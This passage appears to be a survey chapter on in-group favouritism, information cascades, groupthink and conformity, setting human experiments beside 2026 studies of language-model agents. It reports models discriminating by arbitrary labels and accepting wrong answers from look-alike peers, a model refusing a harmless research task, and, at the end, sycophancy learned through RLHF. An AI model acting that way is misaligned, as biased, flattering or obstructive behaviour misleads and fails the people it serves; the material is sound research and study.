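Ignoring colour is also an equilibrium in this simplified version, since an agent gains nothing by refusing partners when nobody else does. The 2011 draft makes the stronger claim that, in the environments it studies, the colour-blind equilibrium is unstable and every stable one involves discrimination. The abstract of the published article claims only that discriminatory equilibria exist. The cautious reading is that rational agents can get trapped in a discriminatory norm, which doesn't imply that they usually will.

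### The minimal-group experiment

People favour their own group even when they have no reputation to protect and no partners to lose. In an experiment published in 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between two other anonymous boys and could give none to himself. The boys tended to favour members of their own group. Psychologists call this the minimal-group experiment because the groups are almost nothing more than labels.

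Several studies from 2026 tried versions of it on language-model agents. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, built a society of 20 agents, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and chose to compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. These choices raised or lowered trust scores between the agents. Lee ran 20 simulations per condition with each of six small open models.

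When the labels were hidden, the agents trusted both groups equally. When the labels were visible, all six models treated their own group better. Qwen3, which showed the largest effect, chose the neutral action 30 percentage points more often with outsiders. None of the models criticised or gossiped more than before. The bias appeared only in who received the friendly acts, so counting friendly and hostile acts would not have revealed it.

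The prompt also showed each agent its current trust scores, so early favouritism could reinforce itself. The final gaps in trust therefore reflect both the label and what happened afterwards. Lee also limited agents to two acts of cooperation or alliance in every ten turns, because one theory of group conflict predicts more hostility when resources are scarce. With this limit, the average trust gap was smaller, not larger, in all six models, partly because the simulation turned any offers beyond the limit into neutral acts.

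Agents also favour their group when they divide points only once. Chen cites a second 2026 paper by Lee, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, for this result. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents in two groups choose among 13 ways of dividing points, each of which traded one recipient's gain against another's loss. The agents favoured their own group when everyone was an agent. The bias disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human, but it could return when agents were unsure whether they were dealing with people. Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a norm of fairness towards humans that applies only when they believe a human is present.

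Labels can also divide agents that share a single goal. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave teams of 9 to 25 agents tasks such as electing a leader with at least three-quarters of the vote. Each team mixed models from different families and succeeded or failed as a whole. When agents could see a family name beside each teammate, they split into factions along those names. They also split when the names were shuffled or replaced with colours, but not when the labels were removed. Labelled teams used 30% more rounds on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

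This favouritism worked against the agents' own goal, because nobody gained from having a leader with the same label and the split made everyone more likely to fail. Favouritism can also affect what agents believe. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents given personalities accepted wrong answers more often from peers who resembled them.

### Free and costly giving

In minimal-group tests of language models before Chen's October 2026 study, the agent that divided the points gave up nothing of its own. Besides comparing labels with shared history, Chen tested whether agents still favour their own group when they have to give up something of their own.

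Each of Chen's societies has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one outsider. The agents involved receive a log of who gave what to whom that marks everyone's group. Afterwards, each agent makes several separate decisions under conditions that differ in one respect, such as whether it sees the labels or the log. It must give away all ten points in the free version but may keep as many as it likes in the costly version.

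Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives the insider minus the number it gives the outsider. The label effect is the favouritism an agent shows when it sees the group labels but has no history. The history effect is the favouritism added when the agent also sees the log of ten rounds. The table gives both effects, in points, for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
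|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Among the twelve OpenAI models with a clear label effect when giving was free, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving became costly. The history effect was small when giving was free because an agent that already gives its own group nearly all ten points based on a label can't give much more.

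Small details of the prompt strongly affected the agents' choices. The prompt for the free version includes the statement that agents receive nothing either way. With that statement, agents gave all ten points to one side in more than half of their decisions. When Chen deleted it, they did so in a quarter. When agents could keep points, they never gave all ten to one side.

Much of the fall from 6 points to 2 occurred because agents that can keep points give fewer away, so the fall overstates how much more evenly they treated the two groups. If an agent would otherwise split evenly, a label effect of 6.2 in the free version means that it gives about 81% of the points to its own group. In Chen's trial of the costly wording, agents kept about four points and the label effect was 2.6. That corresponds to about 4.3 points for the insider and 1.7 for the outsider, so 72% of what they gave still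 went to their own group.

The same caution applies to the history effect. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, while those with one kept at most 2.8 in all but two of the OpenAI models. Agents with a history therefore had more points to give unequally. But generosity alone can't explain the pattern. The history effect rose with the number of rounds an agent had played, reaching its maximum after two rounds in some models and still rising after ten or twenty in others. It also extended to newcomers who had a group label but had never interacted with anyone.

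Chen also tested whether the bias continues once the labels are hidden. Agents with a history still favoured members of their own group when the prompt showed only names, because they remembered which individuals belonged to which group. When Chen gave the same candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

### Doing what the group has done

To find out what about the history mattered, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with scripted ones. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other side. In a fourth, each group favoured itself, but the agent would later judge an insider who had been stingy towards it and an outsider who had been generous. This set the group's general behaviour against the record of individuals. The agents then made the costly decision with the labels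 hidden.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

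Negative numbers mean that the agent gave more to the outsider. Favouritism almost disappeared after an even-handed history, and every model favoured the other group after watching its own group do so. This reversal is evidence against a fixed in-group bias. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do, use labels to extend this behaviour to strangers, and set it aside when they know enough about an individual. However, the four smallest OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 mini, still favoured the stingy insider.

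A model that treats groups equally in one society may not do so in another. In the live rounds, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after a scripted history in which others had favoured theirs. Favouritism was 5.0 points when the script showed only others' past decisions and 0.2 when it showed only Astra's own. In the live rounds, every Astra agent began by splitting evenly, so each saw an even-handed society and continued in the same way. The even split was a convention created by the agents' opening moves, and a different opening could have led to a divided society.

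Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live play, but conformity alone can't explain its behaviour. It copied generosity towards the other group and rewarded a generous outsider, yet it hardly favoured its own group even when everyone else did. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, which limits how far the model conforms. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, followed the scripts in both directions and behaved much more like Astra.

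"Conformity" is also slightly too narrow a word for most of the other models. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured their own group by between 4.5 and 8.2 points when the script showed them only their own past decisions. An agent that repeats its past decisions is being consistent rather than moving towards what others do. Reciprocity may also play a part, because in a society where each group favours itself, the agent has received the most from insiders. The scripts are strong evidence that favouritism follows observed behaviour, but weaker evidence that imitation of others is the main reason.

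An agent that wanted as many points as possible in Chen's final decisions would keep all ten instead of favouring its own group, since each decision was separate and nobody could reward or punish it afterwards. In Pęski and Szentes's model, an agent that favours its own group protects its future income. Chen's agents behaved as if they too had future income to protect, though they didn't. They may have been following a habit that serves agents well in longer relationships, or just continuing the pattern in the prompt.

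### Where the account succeeded and failed

Chen tested the explanation on situations it was not designed for. In one, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. In 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave much less even to members who had taken no part. Apologising or repaying the stolen points helped, but in 14 models a public reprimand by the rest of the group helped most. With GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism 15 rounds after the mistreatment was 2.3 points if nothing had been done, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. This fits the explanation, because a reprimand is evidence about how the whole group behaves.

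In this account, a group's habits are also distinct from one member's conduct. When a member was caught cheating, agents in 14 of the 15 models gave that member nothing and treated the other members almost exactly as before.

By the same reasoning, Chen expected agents to become more generous towards their group after a member won a prize and shared it, but gifts to other members stayed within 0.15 points of their usual level in every model except the two smallest. Chen suggests that one act changes an individual's reputation, while agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour. This is plausible, since favouritism grew with the number of rounds, but Chen offered the explanation only after seeing the result. A better test would have winners share their prizes in several rounds.

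The predictions for agents that changed groups were only partly right. Chen expected them to treat strangers according to their new label while continuing to reward former companions who had been good to them. In 14 of the 15 models, agents favoured strangers with the new label. But only some models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, kept rewarding their old companions. Others, including GPT-5.6 Terra, switched entirely to favouring the new group, although Terra had given great weight to individual records in the scripted histories.

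### Prompts, memories and refusals

Some researchers doubt that experiments of this kind reveal anything about social behaviour. As Chen recounts, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that researchers can't tell whether behaviour that seems to emerge among language models actually comes from leaked training data. A model's training data may include descriptions of Tajfel's experiment and of how participants are supposed to behave. Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined studies of language-model societies and found that 90% broke at least one principle of valid design. Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who claim a norm has emerged should test the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

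Chen's own results support part of the worry about prompts. In the free version, rewording the instructions changed the label effect by 3 to 5 points. In the costly version, rewording them in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10. Nine of the fifteen OpenAI models showed a substantial history effect under all four wordings, and Chen limits the strong form of the claim to those nine.

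The scripted histories are a good answer to the worry that the model is only remembering earlier experiments, because a model repeating Tajfel's findings would favour its own group regardless of how that group had just behaved. They still can't rule out the possibility, raised earlier, that the model is going along with others out of a copied habit.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether the open model gpt-oss-120B was drawing on remembered experiments by varying how recognisable the study was. The model divided points between groups, and the prompt either named the experiment or presented the same task as routine. The groups were either Tajfel's admirers of Klee and Kandinsky or invented groups chosen by coin flip. Most strikingly, the model sometimes refused to take part.

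| Groups | Refusals, routine task | Refusals, experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Coin-flip groups | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Most replies were therefore still usable, and refusals fell below 5% when the prompt gave the model a personality, whether agreeable or disagreeable. When the prompt named the experiment, the remaining replies showed modest favouritism. The gap between insiders and outsiders was about 22 to 25% of the points for the Klee and Kandinsky groups, against about 35% in human studies. It was about 13 to 15% for the coin-flip groups, as one would expect if some of the effect came from the model recognising the original experiment.

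Refusals make these figures hard to interpret because the model might have divided the points differently in the cases it declined. If every refusal in the most affected condition had been an even split, the gap there would fall to between 16 and 19%. Bose therefore treats the refusals as the main finding and the favouritism as uncertain. The group experiment used only one model, which gave up nothing by awarding points, so the results are relevant to the free version of Chen's task but provide little evidence about the costly one.

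Like the learners in the boat game, the reinforcement learners in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* had no human text to copy; they began with no knowledge and learned from images and rewards. They developed biases based on arbitrary colours because they came to associate the colours they met more often with reward. Enough good experiences with the other colour removed the bias, but it took longer to unlearn than to learn.

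## Copying others because they may know more

The rowing agent in the opening example chose a purple partner partly because the two boats ahead had left with purple partners. Copying those boats makes sense if the agents in them knew more, but they may have been copying too. Two papers published independently in 1992 showed how such copying can mislead a crowd of agents who all reason correctly. Abhijit Banerjee called it herd behaviour, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) called it an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

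### How a cascade starts

Suppose on any given day either the purple or the teal rowers are better, with equal probability. Agents come to the river one at a time and choose a colour. Each has a private signal, such as a glimpse of the morning's practice, that points to the better colour two times in three. Each also sees which colours earlier agents chose, but not their signals or how their crossings went. An agent that thinks both colours are equally likely to be better tosses a coin.

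Under Bayes's rule, each piece of this evidence multiplies the odds on purple by the probability of seeing it if purple is better, divided by the probability of seeing it if teal is better. A purple signal has probability 2/3 if purple is better and 1/3 if teal is better, so it doubles the odds on purple, while a teal signal halves them.

1. Ada arrives first and has a purple signal. The odds on purple are 2 to 1, so she picks purple, and everyone behind her can infer what her signal was.
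2. Ben sees Ada's choice. If his signal is purple, the odds are 4 to 1 and he picks purple. If it is teal, the odds are even and he tosses a coin.
3. Cleo sees that Ada and Ben both picked purple. Ben had a 5/6 chance of doing so if purple is better (2/3 plus half of 1/3) and a 2/3 chance if teal is better (1/3 plus half of 2/3). His choice therefore multiplies the odds by 5/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1.25, which brings them to 2.5 to 1. Even if Cleo's own signal is teal, the odds on purple are still 1.25 to 1, so she picks purple.
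4. Dev knows that Cleo would have picked purple with either signal, so he learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds of 2.5 to 1 and also picks purple, as does everyone after him.

Odds of 2.5 to 1 mean that the crowd is right 5/7 of the time and wrong about 29% of the time. An agent who saw nobody else would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching the others hardly helps. Yet by the hundredth agent, the crowd has received a hundred signals, and someone who could see just 21 of them and followed the majority would be wrong less than 6% of the time.

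If Ada and Ben choose different colours, their signals cancel out and Cleo is in the position Ada was in. This happens in two out of nine pairs, so the chance that no cascade has started after ten agents is about 1 in 1,800. The order of the signals also matters. If the first four are purple, purple, teal, teal, everyone picks purple, but if the same four arrive in the opposite order, everyone picks teal.

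These agents all act rationally. Cleo does best for herself by ignoring her signal, but this hides it from everyone behind her, who could have used it. Agents facing even odds could help those behind them by following their own signals instead of tossing a coin. They would be right just as often, and wrong cascades would fall from 29% to 20%.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys later work and gives real cases. Patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. Employers treat a gap in a CV as a sign that other employers have rejected the applicant. Such inferences can be reasonable, but one early rejection, perhaps a mistaken one, may lead to many more.

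### What a cascade needs, and what breaks it

The agents at the river can only choose between two colours, so their choices reveal little about what they believe. If each agent instead announced how likely it thought purple was to be better, the next could work out the previous agent's signal exactly and no evidence would be lost. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch credit In Ho Lee with showing that when agents can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one. Banerjee's model is an exception because his agents can choose any number between 0 and 1 but are rewarded only for choosing exactly the right one. An agent who sees another's number therefore does better to copy it exactly than to adjust it slightly towards its own signal.

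A cascade also needs a limit on how strong a signal can be. At the river, no signal favors either choice by more than 2 to 1, so none can outweigh odds of 2.5 to 1. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen 2000), the standard source on what happens without such a limit, shows that if signals can be arbitrarily strong, someone eventually arrives with enough evidence to contradict the crowd, and the crowd ends up on the right choice. Even rare strong signals help a lot. If one agent in a hundred watched the whole practice and is right 99% of the time, a cascade that overrides everyone's signal can start only when the odds pass 99 to 1, so it would be wrong at most 1% of the time.

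Smith and Sørensen's paper also describes a different failure that can occur when agents want different things. If some agents want a fast crossing and others a quiet one, an observer can't tell whether a choice reflects evidence or taste. Beliefs may then settle at a point where both kinds of agent keep making varied choices, but nobody can learn anything more from them.

Finally, agents must see earlier choices before making their own. If the first 21 agents chose without seeing one another's choices, everyone after them could follow the majority and be wrong less than 6% of the time. Each of the 21 would be wrong one time in three, slightly more often than if they had seen earlier choices.

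Who goes first can also matter. If Ada's signal were right 68% of the time and everyone else's 67%, Ben would always defer to her. The crowd would then be right 68% of the time instead of 71%, so improving one agent's evidence would make the others worse off. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

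Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. Suppose a thousand agents have picked purple and someone then publishes one more signal, no more accurate than Ada's, that points to teal. The odds on purple fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and the next agent with a teal signal picks teal. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such releases help in a line of 1,000 agents whose signals are right 75% of the time. Without a release, the crowd reaches the correct cascade 81% of the time. One release on average raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

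This fragility distinguishes cascades from the conventions and group norms described earlier. A purple agent who expects punishment for rowing with a teal partner will still avoid teal partners after learning that they row well.

### People rely on their own signals too much

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the classic laboratory test in 1997. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another held the opposite mix. In each round they chose an urn at random. Six participants then took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. Correct guesses were paid. A ball indicated the right urn two times in three, like the signals at the river. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses gave someone good reason to ignore their own ball, and some settled on the wrong urn.

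Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and again saw substantial cascades in a version that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports. The original design, which paid only for accuracy, is the better test of the theory, because a reward for conforming gives people a reason to copy even if they learn nothing from others.

People copy less than Bayes's rule advises, however. Duffy et al. (2019) report a meta-analysis which found that people generally give too much weight to their own signals and too little to social information. Using data from 13 experiments, Georg Weizsäcker (2010) found that the average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. These odds account for other participants' actual mistakes, so distrust of careless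 predecessors can't explain the result. If Cleo's signal at the river is teal, the odds that it is wrong are only 1.25 to 1, so a typical person in her place would stick with teal.

This error costs the person who makes it money, but it helps everyone further back in the line, because a choice that depends on a private signal reveals something about that signal.

### Rational groupthink

Ada and Ben each choose once and leave, but members of a committee or traders in a market keep receiving new evidence and can change their minds. Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2021) proved in *Rational Groupthink* that this mostly doesn't solve the problem.

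The main example is a group of sellers in different cities, such as theatre owners who all have the same new musical. The musical is either popular everywhere or unpopular everywhere. In each period, every owner observes local demand, which is a noisy private signal, chooses a high or a low price, and then sees the prices the others chose. An owner earns 1 if the price suits the musical and 0 if not, whatever the others charge, so matching the others brings no reward in itself. The owners update their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

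Suppose there are 100 owners and one period's local demand points to the right price only 54% of the time (the accuracy that Harel and colleagues' example implies for a group of 100). In the first period, each owner knows only their own local demand, so their prices are 100 independent pieces of evidence. If 58 choose the high price and 42 the low one, the odds that the musical is popular are about 13 to 1. A typical period's local demand changes an owner's odds by only about a fifth, so in the second period practically everyone charges the high price whatever their local demand, and from then on their prices reveal almost nothing new.

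About one such majority in fourteen is wrong. When the majority is wrong, each owner keeps collecting evidence for the low price, but one owner's evidence would take about 128 periods on average to offset odds of 13 to 1. If the owners shared their demand figures, they could offset those odds within two periods.

In practice the wait is even longer, because agreement becomes evidence. An owner with terrible figures would have cut the price, so after each period without a cut, the others can infer that nobody has figures that bad. Each owner therefore needs more contrary evidence before dissenting. Harel and colleagues proved that if everyone goes on choosing the wrong action for long enough, it becomes almost certain that *every* member's private evidence strongly favours the right one. This doesn't happen in a wrong cascade at the river, where each agent has one signal and about a third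 of those signals are wrong.

Their main theorem compares how quickly the chance of error falls in the long run. When signals follow a bell curve and r is the rate at which a lone agent learns, the chance of error after t periods is approximately as follows.

| Who is learning | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | e^(−rt) |
| n agents who share their signals | e^(−nrt) |
| n agents who see only one another's choices | at least e^(−4rt) |

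The last line doesn't depend on n, so a group of any size that sees only choices eventually makes more errors than four agents who share their signals. In a group of 100, at most 4% of the private evidence reaches the others. With other kinds of signal, the limit may differ from four, but it still doesn't grow with the group.

The theorem is about the long run, but Harel and colleagues' simulations show large losses in accuracy early on. In period 10, agents in groups of 40 or 100 who saw only one another's prices were wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 0.07% if they had shared their signals. By period 30, three agents who shared their signals did better than 40 who didn't.

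This happens because the agents all watch one another. If one agent watches others who watch nobody, their choices remain independent, and the observer learns faster the more of them there are. Harel and colleagues also found signs in simulations that agents who don't follow Bayes's rule could learn faster as a group.

The model assumes that agents care only about the current period, and each choice is optimal for such an agent. An agent that cared about later periods might sometimes choose differently to learn from the others' reactions. Harel and colleagues conjecture that their results would still hold, but they haven't proved it. The groups Irving Janis described were striving for unanimity, and wanting approval is a separate reason to agree. The theatre owners aren't seeking unanimity or approval, but their contrary evidence still goes unused.

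### Language models with private signals

Experimenters can tell a language model exactly how accurate each piece of evidence is, then compare its answer with the one Bayes's rule gives. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes such a test on nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In each trial, the model received one private signal and saw the decisions of one to three advisers, then chose between two options and stated its confidence. The signal and each adviser had the same chance of being right, which was 66.7% in a medical task, 70% in an investment task and 55% in a legal task.

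The models chose the likelier option more often when the evidence for it was stronger. In the medical task, they chose it 94% of the time when its probability was 67%, and every time when it was 89%. The researchers also estimated how much weight the models gave to each source, where 1 is the correct weight under Bayes's rule. In the medical and investment tasks, the models gave all sources a weight below 1. In the legal task, they gave the private signal a weight of 0.81 and the advisers more than 1.55. If one adviser disagrees with the private signal, the two options are equally likely under Bayes's rule, but these weights favor the adviser's option.

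The researchers interpret this as something like social pressure taking over when evidence is weak. More simply, people may have slightly overestimated the advisers' accuracy, without any wish to fit in. If the weights multiply the logarithm of the odds, as is usual in such analyses, a weight of 1.55 means treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as one who is right 58% of the time. Each level of accuracy also appeared in only one task, so something about legal cases could have produced the difference.

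Each adviser in this test had independent evidence, so the models never had to work out that some choices were copies, as Dev does with Cleo's. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, came closer to a real cascade by repeating Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino's experiment with 32 finance professionals. Traders took turns to buy or sell an asset of unknown value. Each had a private signal and could see the earlier trades. The price adjusted to those trades, so it already reflected much of what earlier traders knew, and traders were often right to follow their own signals.

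| | Four language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private signal | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in an information cascade | 0–9% | about 20% |

When the models did ignore their signals, they traded against the trend instead of joining it. Hansen and Lee count decisions based on private information as rational, but they found that the models relied on it too heavily and sometimes lost money by ignoring what earlier trades revealed. Given a prompt that explained how to maximise profit, the models ignored their own signals when that was optimal, but they were still reluctant to herd. They also made very few rational decisions when the experimenters used red for a signal of high value and green for one of low value, so they weren't simply calculating.

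Copying is useful only if the agents being copied act on what they know. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a queueing experiment with language models as customers. Some knew how good a product was, and others had to infer it from the length of the wait. No model reproduced all of the original human results. Some of the informed customers didn't reliably buy the good product and avoid the bad one, so even a perfect reasoner further back in the queue would have had poor evidence.

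*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, a study from October 2026, seems to point the other way. It compares language models with people in Music Lab, an experiment in which participants chose songs to download and could see how often others had downloaded them. The language models made recommendations instead. The study measures herding by KL divergence, which is larger the more two distributions differ. When popularity counts were visible but the options were in random order, the models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure. When the options were ranked by popularity, it was about four times as high. Models that reason before answering herded much less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure in the ranked version.

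The materials and tasks differed from those in the human experiment, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. No one in this study had a private signal of known accuracy, so we can't use Bayes's rule to calculate how much the models should have copied, and they may have copied more than people without copying too much.

The evidence so far suggests that language models mostly copy less than they would if they followed Bayes's rule when their private signal is clear, and may copy more than that when it is weak. The legal task and the popularity experiment both fit this pattern, but neither shows that the strength of the signal is the cause. A better test would vary the accuracy of the signals within a single task and let each model see the choices of the models before it.

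## Agreeing in order to be accepted

An agent in an information cascade copies others because they may know more, so a little new evidence can stop the copying. An agent may also agree with others because it wants their approval. New evidence then matters less, because the agent may already believe the others are wrong.

### Different tastes, same behaviour

*A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) models people who care about both what they do and their standing with others. Their standing depends on the tastes that others infer from their behaviour, because nobody can see tastes directly.

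Suppose a rowing club has 100 members. Of these, 54 prefer to train three evenings a week, 18 prefer two, 18 prefer four, 5 prefer one and 5 prefer five. The club thinks most highly of people who prefer three. Members lose points equal to the square of the difference between the number of evenings they train and the number they prefer. They also lose *w* points of esteem for each evening between three and the number the club thinks they prefer.

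Suppose *w* is 2 and everyone who prefers two, three or four evenings trains three. The club can't tell these 90 people apart, so it treats each of them as 0.4 evenings from the ideal, their average distance.

1. A member who prefers four evenings loses 1 by training three, plus 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 in esteem, or 1.8 in total. Openly preferring four would cost 2, so this member conforms.
2. A member who prefers five would lose 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 by training three, but only 2 × 2 = 4 by training five. This member doesn't conform.
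3. Training four evenings is no compromise. If the club took it as a sign of preferring four, members who prefer five would do it too, at a cost of only 1 + 2 = 3. The club therefore suspects anyone who trains four evenings of preferring five, and a small departure from the norm costs as much esteem as a large one.

The same calculation for other values of *w* gives the evenings that each kind of member trains.

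| Weight on esteem (*w*) | Prefers 1 | Prefers 2 | Prefers 3 | Prefers 4 | Prefers 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Bernheim's general result follows the same pattern. Nobody conforms if status matters little, but if it matters enough, many people with different tastes follow one rigid standard.

Each member's choice is optimal given what the others do and think, but the club as a whole loses. When *w* is 2, the 36 members who conform against their own taste each gain 0.2 compared with a club where everyone is open. The 54 who really like three evenings each lose 0.8, because other members can no longer tell them from the 36 who conform.

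People at the extremes don't always refuse to conform. *A Theory of Hypocrisy*, which builds on Bernheim's model, gives conditions under which the least esteemed people behave like the most esteemed ones while others do not.

### Janis's groupthink

In his essay *Groupthink*, Irving Janis tried to explain why President Kennedy's able advisers backed the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He saw the same problem in the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and in the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

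Janis thought that groupthink arises only in cohesive groups. *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* (Aldag, 2022) describes the conditions that increase the danger in his theory: isolation, members who are alike, a leader who pushes a favoured option, the lack of a methodical procedure, and stress. Janis listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and stereotype their opponents. They also put pressure on doubters, censor themselves and mistake silence for agreement. Some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

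The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, objected to the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum but kept quiet in the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside and told him not to push the matter further. This looks like Bernheim's kind of conformity, in which people hide what they think to protect their standing. But Janis believed that in groupthink, members mostly absorb the group's norms and stop doubting without any threat of punishment. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a reanalysis by Clark McCauley, which found that advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions agreed in public without being convinced, while those in four other cases accepted the group's view.

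Later tests gave the theory mixed support. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten historical decisions. They agreed with Janis about which of his original cases involved groupthink, but found no sign that cohesion had caused it. Case studies are weak evidence because researchers often start from a known disaster, and almost any group that failed will have ignored some warning.

Esser also reviewed eleven laboratory studies, which gave little support to the role of cohesion. Three found *less* self-censorship in cohesive groups. The evidence on leadership was more consistent. Groups with directive leaders generally discussed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Aldag is harsher about the theory as a whole, citing an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction.

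### Denial that spreads

People may also ignore bad news because hope feels better than dread. Bénabou's *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013) showed how this denial can spread through a group even if nobody wants approval, has private information or gains by matching the others.

Suppose a team has a project that is good with probability 0.8 and otherwise bad, and everyone receives the same news about which it is. If the whole team works on it, each member eventually gains 10 from a good project or loses 10 from a bad one. A fifth of that result comes from the member's own work and the rest from colleagues'. Working reduces a member's payoff by 1. While waiting, members also enjoy or suffer a quarter of the gain or loss they expect.

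When the news is bad, a member who faces it stops working. A member who ignores it keeps working and ends up worse off by 3, of which 1 is effort and 0.2 × 10 = 2 is extra losses. Whether ignoring the news is worth this loss depends on the other members.

- If they face the news, they stop working, and a member who also faces it expects 0. Ignoring it lets the member look forward to 10, which is worth 2.5 in pleasant anticipation. This is less than 3, so the member faces the news.
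- If they ignore it, a member who faces the news expects to lose 8 through their work, which costs 2 in dread. A member who ignores it looks forward to 6, worth 1.5. (The figure is 6 instead of 10 because people who know they ignore bad news can't fully trust good news.) Moving from dread to hope is worth 3.5, so the member ignores the news.

Both realism and shared denial are therefore equilibria. Averaged over good and bad projects, a member of a team in denial is 2.7 worse off than a member of a realistic team. Bénabou calls the mechanism "Mutually Assured Delusion". It also explains why a group might protect dissenters in advance but want to silence them once bad news arrives.

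The effect reverses if colleagues' mistaken optimism is useful. Suppose the bad project would still earn each member 2 if everyone worked on it. A member who faces the news while the others keep working now expects to earn 1.6 instead of losing 8. This member has less to dread, so the others' denial makes them more realistic. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff keep issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession.

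In this model, cohesion means that members share a fate and can't easily leave, so experiments that compare friends with strangers don't test it. The model also predicts that workers will follow their manager into realism or denial if the manager's decisions affect them much more than theirs affect the manager.

There is some evidence that people who stand to lose from bad news believe their own optimism. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble in which managers who dealt in mortgage securities were more likely to buy a home at the peak than property lawyers or analysts of other industries. This is evidence against the idea that the managers knowingly sold bad investments, but it doesn't show that they got their optimism from one another. Denial is also optimal only if hope is part of the payoff. If only the final result matters, each member in the example makes a mistake that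 reduces the payoff by 3.

### How rewarding approval rewards agreement

A language model can learn to agree with users without hoping to gain anything by it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's view when disagreeing would be more accurate or show better judgement. One likely source is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually has three steps.

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
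2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers that people choose.
3. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF increases agreement with false claims. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

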